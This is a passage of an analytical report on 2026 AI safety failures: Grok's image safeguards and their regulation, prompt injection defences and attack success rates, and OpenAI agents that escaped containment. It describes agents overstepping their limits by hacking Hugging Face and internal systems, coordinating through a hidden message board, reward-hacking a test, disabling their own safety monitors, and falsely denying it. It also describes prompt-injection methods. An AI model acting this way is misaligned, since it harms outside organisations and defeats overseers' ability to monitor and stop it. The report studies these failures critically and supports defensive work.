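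Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its results don't show how Grok handled the most serious requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or near-identical prompts from the reporters, which shows that better protection was possible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can scan a picture for children and make the system more cautious when it finds one. He added that such checks slow the service, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

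Evidence from later in the year is weaker. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on xAI's platform. Old images can stay online after a generator stops making new ones, so the finding is better evidence of poor content removal than of how the model behaved in June.

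### How each company checked its fix

Neither Microsoft nor xAI appears to have published failure rates from before and after its changes, whereas OpenAI at least partly did so for ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Journalists publicly tested the changes instead. This was easy with Microsoft's tool, because anyone could type a blocked phrase and see the refusal, or type "car accident" and see that the tool still produced violent images. Microsoft could also have tested the update with the prompts Jones had collected since December. If it ran them all after the update, it either missed the failure that CNBC found or accepted it.

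Grok's restrictions were harder for outsiders to verify, since what it blocked could depend on the user's country, their subscription status, and whether they used Grok's X account or the app. A sound check would have involved running the same prompts in every combination, before and after each change, along with requests for harmless edits to see how many Grok wrongly refused. xAI may have done this privately, but it gave no sign of this in its public answers.

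### Regulators and the European ban

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) called the restrictions of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. It had concluded that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in this case, so the investigation could cover Grok on X but not xAI's separate service.

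In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found a different fault, which let some accounts see pornography without proving the user's age, and that X had corrected it at once. Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law over Grok. If it finds that X did, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

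On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. On 26 January, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its service, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. X had published three annual risk reports under the Act, but none assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote in December. Authorities in California, India and Malaysia also opened inquiries.

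Vergnolle thinks Europe needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. Nevertheless, since 2 December 2026, a new rule in the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

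The ban does not require developers to remove the ability from the model. A provider may sell an image generator in the EU if it has "adequate technical safeguards". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both can be applied around a model, like the controls that Microsoft and xAI added. Much of the ban's effect therefore depends on what regulators accept as adequate. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

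## Prompt injection: a flaw that developers have reduced but not removed

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while carrying out a user's request. The request itself is harmless, unlike in the Microsoft and xAI cases, where users asked for harmful pictures. The flaw is most dangerous in AI agents, which can act on what they read by sending emails, buying goods or deleting files. OpenAI and Anthropic have released agents that work inside a web browser, and both companies acknowledge that the flaw remains.

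### How a CV can become an instruction

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors, in December 2025. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to score the CV, followed by the CV itself. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may follow that instruction.

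A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, and train the model to prioritize the recruiter's words. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them.

Engineers have solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable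 deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

### What each defence leaves over

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for the agent in its browser, Atlas. The company built a second model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes hidden text, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model uses the record of the run to improve the text. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work. In one such attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI released a retrained version to all Atlas users.

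Training a model on more attacks does not always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model, one finding 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. This was a small test on known weak spots, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist little else.

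The same researchers built a system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

Classifiers can scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5 that this scanning cut successful attacks in coding tasks from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%. Classifiers can miss new wordings, which is also why David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Classifiers can also discard content the user needs. When a detector called PromptGuard protected the small model in the PIPETTE experiments, the agent finished the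 user's task only 16.19% of the time under one attack, because the detector threw out whole emails and documents.

An agent can also ask the user for confirmation, as Atlas does before some consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This only helps if the user reads each request, and people who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them, much as the Therac-25's operators got used to pressing "P". Users also tend to see only an agent's final answer, so they may never notice if it does something harmful without asking.

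Limits on access reduce the damage an attack can do. When Anthropic began testing Claude in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it blocked some categories of website, including financial services. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users stay logged out of websites when the task allows it. David C favours a stricter rule, under which a model processing someone's text has no more privileges than that person, so an agent reading a stranger's email could not open private files. This rule is difficult to apply because people want an assistant to read strangers' emails and act on them.

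The most thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. In a simple version, one model receives only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text, such as an email, but has no tools, so it can only return information such as a date. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step, but it can still make the second model return the wrong date. The design also works poorly when the agent has to read a page before deciding what to do next.

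### Published success rates

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment, but often succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers tests by the security company Gray Swan, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI has also compared human testers with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. The 1% rate below comes from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*.

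"Added defences" are defences around the model, such as classifiers, except in the PIPETTE row, where the defence is the training itself. Where Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 or a later model both with and without extended reasoning, the figures are for the tests with it.

| System | Test set | Attempts | Added defences | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Anthropic's browser attacks | Share of attacks | Off / on | 23.6% / 11.2% | Anthropic |
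| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic's adaptive browser attacks | Share of attacks, with 100 attempts per environment | On | 1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | Unclear | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use through the screen | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser scenarios | Share of attempts, 10 per scenario | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.08% | Anthropic |
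| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The same 129 browser scenarios | Share of attempts, 10 per scenario | Off / on | 3.70% / 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 coding scenarios | Share of attempts, 200 per scenario | Off / on | 0.56% / 0.18% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 computer-use scenarios | Share of attempts, 200 per scenario | Off / on | 0.54% / 0.25% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark | 1 / 15 | Off | 0.2% / 2.0% | Anthropic |
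| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark | 1 / 15 | Unclear | 3.1% / 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests of agents | Average over the tests | Unclear | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect injection scenarios | Share of scenarios, human testers / GPT-Red | Unclear | 13% / 84% | OpenAI |
| Small models trained with PIPETTE | 40 known weak spots | About 250 | On | Up to 10% | Help Net Security |

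The figures within a row, with defences off and on, can be compared because the model and the test stay the same. The browser results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can also be compared. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 88% less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8.

The IPI benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies. Gray Swan, government institutes in the UK and the US, and several developers built it from 1,130 attacks that worked across different models. Claude did better than the competitors Anthropic tested. Added defences can't explain this lead, because Anthropic ran Claude without any, while the competitors' public versions may have had some.

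Most other comparisons are unreliable. In Anthropic's IPI results, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most robust of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and 43.9% of the time against Luna, the least robust. OpenAI's own tests put the two in the opposite order, at 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. For the older Opus 4.8, VentureBeat found that rates differed by an order of magnitude depending on whether the model was coding, browsing or doing other work.

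A low rate may also reflect a weak attacker. Against the same model, GPT-Red succeeded in more than six times as many scenarios as human testers did. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking tool had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5, so a tool that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

### What happens over repeated attempts

A 1% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

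$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or 63%. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Published results can be used to check both assumptions.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
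| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

In each case, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. (Opus 4.5 also reached 63% after 100 attempts, but that is a coincidence, since it started from 4.7%.) Repetition probably helped less because failures cluster in a few situations. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario.

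Because of this clustering, users whose tasks fall in the weak spots face a much higher risk than the average suggests, while other users face less. After a fix, a developer should therefore check the individual scenarios as well as the average. In this test, the added defences cut the average from 0.54% to 0.25% but left the one weak scenario open.

### Whether developers can eliminate it

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune and that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk", though it hopes for agents that can handle valuable tasks without significant danger. David C, writing for the NCSC, describes prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant but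 did not publish absolute attack success rates.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful, because no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser test scenarios when the added defences were on. By the rule of three, however, that result is compatible with attacks succeeding within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic warns that success against known attacks can create a false sense of security, and it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 when it published the system card.

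### The argument over releasing browser agents

OpenAI defends its release of Atlas by pointing to the product's usefulness and steady improvement. The company says it can find new attacks internally, retrain the agent and make successful attacks harder. Anthropic adds that its tests deliberately favor attackers, who in practice don't know exactly how a target is set up and risk detection each time they try. Anthropic cited its progress when it moved Claude for Chrome from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers.

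Willison (2025) objected to the first Chrome pilot, calling its 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode that produced that figure. By default, Claude needed permission for each site and asked before high-risk actions.

Prompt injections succeed much less often against later models, which weakens Willison's objection but does not answer it. OpenAI's comparison with scams is partly fair, since people still use email despite fraud. But as Anthropic notes, hidden text on one public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a victim. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

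How much protection an agent needs depends on what it can do. An assistant that summarises public pages without access to private accounts can do little harm when it fails, but one that can read a user's email and send money needs far better protection. David C advises organisations not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 because few websites had built in protection.

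### What happens to reports from outsiders

Outside researchers often find these failures. After OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, several researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent, according to Fortune (2025). The browser company Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

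Not every developer has a way to receive such findings. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Model providers were the most likely to state which AI reports they would accept.

Even a company with a channel for reporting flaws may rule out certain reports in advance. Piao and colleagues found that policies accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time, compared with 91% for vulnerabilities defined by conventional security goals. They accepted reports of jailbreaks, in which users try to bypass a model's restrictions, only 27% of the time, and reports of false statements by the model only 17% of the time.

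The study's title contains one argument for such exclusions, that some risks of abuse are part of how a product works. An agent that reads web pages for its user will read hostile ones, and blocking one reported text does not remove the flaw. Piao and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that the consequence matters more than the mechanism. If a hidden instruction makes an agent leak private data, the leak is a security failure whether or not anyone can write a complete patch. This second view is the better basis for a policy, because a developer that can't eliminate the flaw can still restrict the agent's access to the data.

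Companies also sometimes leave a reported flaw unfixed without explicitly refusing to fix it. According to Piao and colleagues, an earlier research team told several companies that their language software was vulnerable to text altered with imperceptible characters. The team got little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at that time.

Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, a shared reporting system that would make it easier to tell several companies about a flaw at once. A reporter fills in one form, with further questions that depend on the type of flaw, and can then send a standardised report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Only six fields are compulsory, while existing forms have between seven and 53 fields in total. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports.

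A single submission is useful for reporting prompt injection because an attack that works on one model often works on others, and many companies' products may run on the same model. But sharing reports more widely also gives more people access to working attacks, so recipients have to protect the reports. FLARE-AI also cannot require developers to fix the flaws reported to them.

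## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents undergoing training or tests at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations that were not involved. Unlike in a prompt injection attack, no outsider had planted an instruction to do this. The agents got past their *containment*, the technical limits that keep an AI agent inside its assigned environment. OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the problem, repaired part of it and resumed testing.

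### A model paused, repaired and restored

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff had access to an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of its failures. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. The test's public rules asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a security scanner. It told the user that it was doing so.

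OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that can pause the work. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions because steps that each look acceptable can form an unacceptable sequence.

OpenAI checked the repair by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged every miss to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access. This was a better check than AECL's after the Hamilton overdose, because it repeated real failures. But a language model can respond differently each time, so a replay without misbehavior may only mean that the model acted differently. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and gave no failure rates.

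Its examples of low-severity misses are not entirely reassuring. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Both did little harm, partly because the actions failed, so a rating based on the outcome is a poor guide to what the same behaviour might do next time.

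OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators found evidence that other agents, which OpenAI had been testing without comparable monitoring, had attacked another company.

### Signals in May and June

During May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the exercises, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. They did both anyway, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left messages on a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

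Training was also reinforcing the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one agent whose task was to rebuild an existing program. It hacked into the original and took the answer from there, and the training process still rewarded it for finishing. OpenAI later found that this kind of complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

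The next signal came on 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and saw that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the day before, but responders did not find evidence of that until July.

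The purpose of the test may help explain the decision. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, so staff expected some signs of hacking, which may have made the alarm harder to interpret.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the shared service down. An alert the next day led responders to discover the takeover. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and by 6 July they had blocked the routes they knew about. They also reported the weakness to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

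OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" responsible for the July response. Yet both the team in late May and the responders on 27 June had seen agents use the board. The May observation was a warning, but it never reached the people who later needed it. The June alert went to staff who could recommend a stop, and they accepted the risk of continuing, apparently without knowing how far the agents had already got.

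OpenAI published two assessments of these lapses on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying article, it conceded fault by writing that they "should have".

The July repair closed the routes that responders had found, but agents found another within about a day of restarting. The repair also rebuilt the shared service and erased the messages, but it did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the main research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and the model retained what it had learned.

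### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

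Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, where agents had been gaining control of more systems. Axios reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

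Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. By then, agents had had unauthorised internet access for 12 days.

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym that day, and OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the attack on 21 July. By 25 July, it had ended all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the activity. OpenAI had recorded all work with that family of models as shut down by 23 July, but later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

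The agents were trying to solve the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents already had an answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the grading system would reject the answer for cheating. The grading system did not check for cheating, so the extra effort gained them nothing. A few agents wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join in.

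### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not use

OpenAI already had a monitor that examines a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before acting. It used this monitor in many training runs and for most of its staff's coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says the version in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

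That claim supports wider monitoring, but it overstates what the company could have expected in July. OpenAI had improved the monitor's detection of these types of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor should do well on that incident.

OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. The company had left these out, along with its safety filters, to measure what the models could do without restraint.

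A hundredfold reduction may still be too small when many agents run at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 10% chance of breaking out and the safeguards cut this to 0.1%. If 1,200 agents act independently, the chance that at least one breaks out is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200}\approx 0.70$$

or 70%. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, repetition helped attackers less than such a formula predicts, because successes clustered in a few weak spots. With a message board, one success can help every other agent. The safeguards therefore have to stop agents from sharing discoveries as well as making each one less likely to break out.

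### The employees' emails

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a *New York Times* report of 29 September by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, says that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full text, which DT Next also published, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

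The *Times* saw messages between the employees and the executives, so this account doesn't rest on memory alone. The employees, who spoke anonymously, are the source for the claim that nothing changed. If they are right, the executives heard the warning, gave a reason for going ahead and overruled it, though the headline describes them as ignoring it.

OpenAI's own findings support the employees' main point, because the company had acknowledged in August that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests involved. More monitoring at the time of the emails might still not have prevented the attack. It would have produced more alerts, but staff would have had to act on them, and in June the staff on call received a genuine alert and let the test continue.

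Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the AI company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by the *Times*. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends of his at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500.

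In DT Next's text, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for safety reports and took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster". Wardle's experience is hard to reconcile with immediate action on every report, though he agreed that staff were responsive once he reached them directly. The *Times* disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI denies the claims.

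### The August safeguards and the escape of 20 September

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes its new safeguards, which included stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring of all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

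OpenAI had another reason for caution, having found on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, its next major model. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Under the new safeguards, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch, when they needed evidence to stop it.

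The rule was tested in practice on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The times come from *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

| Step | August safeguard | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces a concern | About 12 minutes after the first successful query |
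| Human response | Safety, security and research staff receive the alert | One staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later |
| Stop | Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false | The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run about 2.5 hours after the alert |

If this alert was of the most serious kind, the August rule called for a pause about 42 minutes after the first successful query. The agent ran for about 162 minutes, nearly four times as long, and detection took only 12 of those minutes.

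The case for resuming training under the August safeguards depended on the network controls keeping agents offline. If they failed, the monitor had to detect any agent that got out, someone had to respond to the alert, and the command to stop had to work. On 20 September the network controls failed. The monitor and the staff member responded quickly, but the automatic stop failed.

Extra filters can make up for one another's misses, but these later steps form a chain, in which every link has to hold:

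$$P(\text{stopped in time}) = P(\text{alert}) \times P(\text{response}\mid\text{alert}) \times P(\text{stop}\mid\text{response})$$

If each step works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 86% of the time. A perfect monitor would raise this to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer that has improved mainly its detection may still be slow to stop an agent. Staff could test the whole chain by triggering a harmless alarm and timing how long the run takes to end.

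The quick alert may not have been typical either. DT Next reports that a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions about that report.

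The escape also complicated a debate among US politicians about compulsory "kill switches". One bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave control of the switch to the companies. An order to stop would not have helped on 20 September unless the switch worked. An executive order signed by California's governor two days earlier addressed this problem more directly by directing officials to check regularly that any kill switch works, Stan reports.

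### A second pause, and agents that weakened their monitors

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it would restart other work only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and attacked its own system to look for more weaknesses. This condition was stricter than the one in July, when OpenAI restarted tests a day after finishing its repairs.

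A different weakness then appeared in agents doing coding work for OpenAI's own staff. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was repairing a testing system and had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat. It switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

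OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, and said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The agents may have followed their instructions too literally, or they may have a tendency to avoid monitoring. The first explanation fits the 3 October case fairly well, because an alert is a kind of message. It doesn't account for the false denial three days later, though an agent that makes a mistake while copying code can also misreport what it did.

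Clearer instructions could prevent a literal misunderstanding, but they would do little about a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI can act without knowing which explanation is right, by moving the monitoring controls out of the agents' reach. The hospitals' physicists wanted similar protection on the Therac-25, in the form of hardware that worked whatever the software did. This has mattered more for OpenAI since August, because the first step in its chain fails when a monitor is missing.

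### What Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. Google has made a similar disclosure. At all three companies, AI systems escaped their test environments and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge, according to DT Next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety record, blamed OpenAI's "very bad security" and sloppy training in particular, but said other developers were not much better. OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, which may reflect worse behaviour, a more thorough search or both.

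### Learning from failures or reacting to them

OpenAI defended its approach in July by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It wrote that a developer should therefore start with limited use, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong and use the failure to design a better test. The long-running model is a good example, since few people used it, staff noticed the trouble and OpenAI restored access only after testing new safeguards.

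The company also delayed research, diverted staff to safety work and published findings that reflect badly on it, including the observation in late May and the rewards for cheating. Its detection improved too. In July, agents had unauthorised internet access for 11 days before an alert exposed them, compared with 12 minutes in September.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the July account of the long-running model, Zvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing its failures in detail. He objects that the industry now expects models to be misaligned and responds only when the misalignment interferes with a planned release. He thinks monitoring and better memory for instructions make incidents rarer, but that the model may still be willing to break its restrictions to finish a task.

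The later incidents strengthen his objection. OpenAI added monitoring to the long-running model but not to the tests in which other agents attacked Hugging Face. In early July it blocked the routes agents had used, but they found another. In September, another agent got through the network controls that OpenAI had tightened in August. The agents that weakened their monitors in October were doing ordinary coding work, not a cyber test.

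Outsiders also forced some of the disclosures. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and other AI executives then pressed for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Outside researchers uncovered a separate June incident in which agents exchanged messages through a German wiki, and OpenAI later confirmed it (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama subpoenaed the company.

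European law may not have required a report, because the research model that led the attack never went on the market. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a model goes on the market.

Aviation accident investigators also react to failures, so doing so is not in itself a mistake. But learning from limited use, as OpenAI proposes, is safe only while the use stays limited. The long-running model's failures were mostly small and internal, whereas the agents in July harmed a company that had never agreed to the experiment. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on containment, which failed in July and again in September.

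Blocking an escape route helps only until agents find another. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely, instead of trying riskier ways to finish it. This training comes closest to addressing the cause of the July attack, since many of the agents' messages concerned tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A convincing test would be to give the retrained agents new impossible tasks in a setting unlike ExploitGym and count how often they still try to get out.

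## How objections are raised, and when they change the decision

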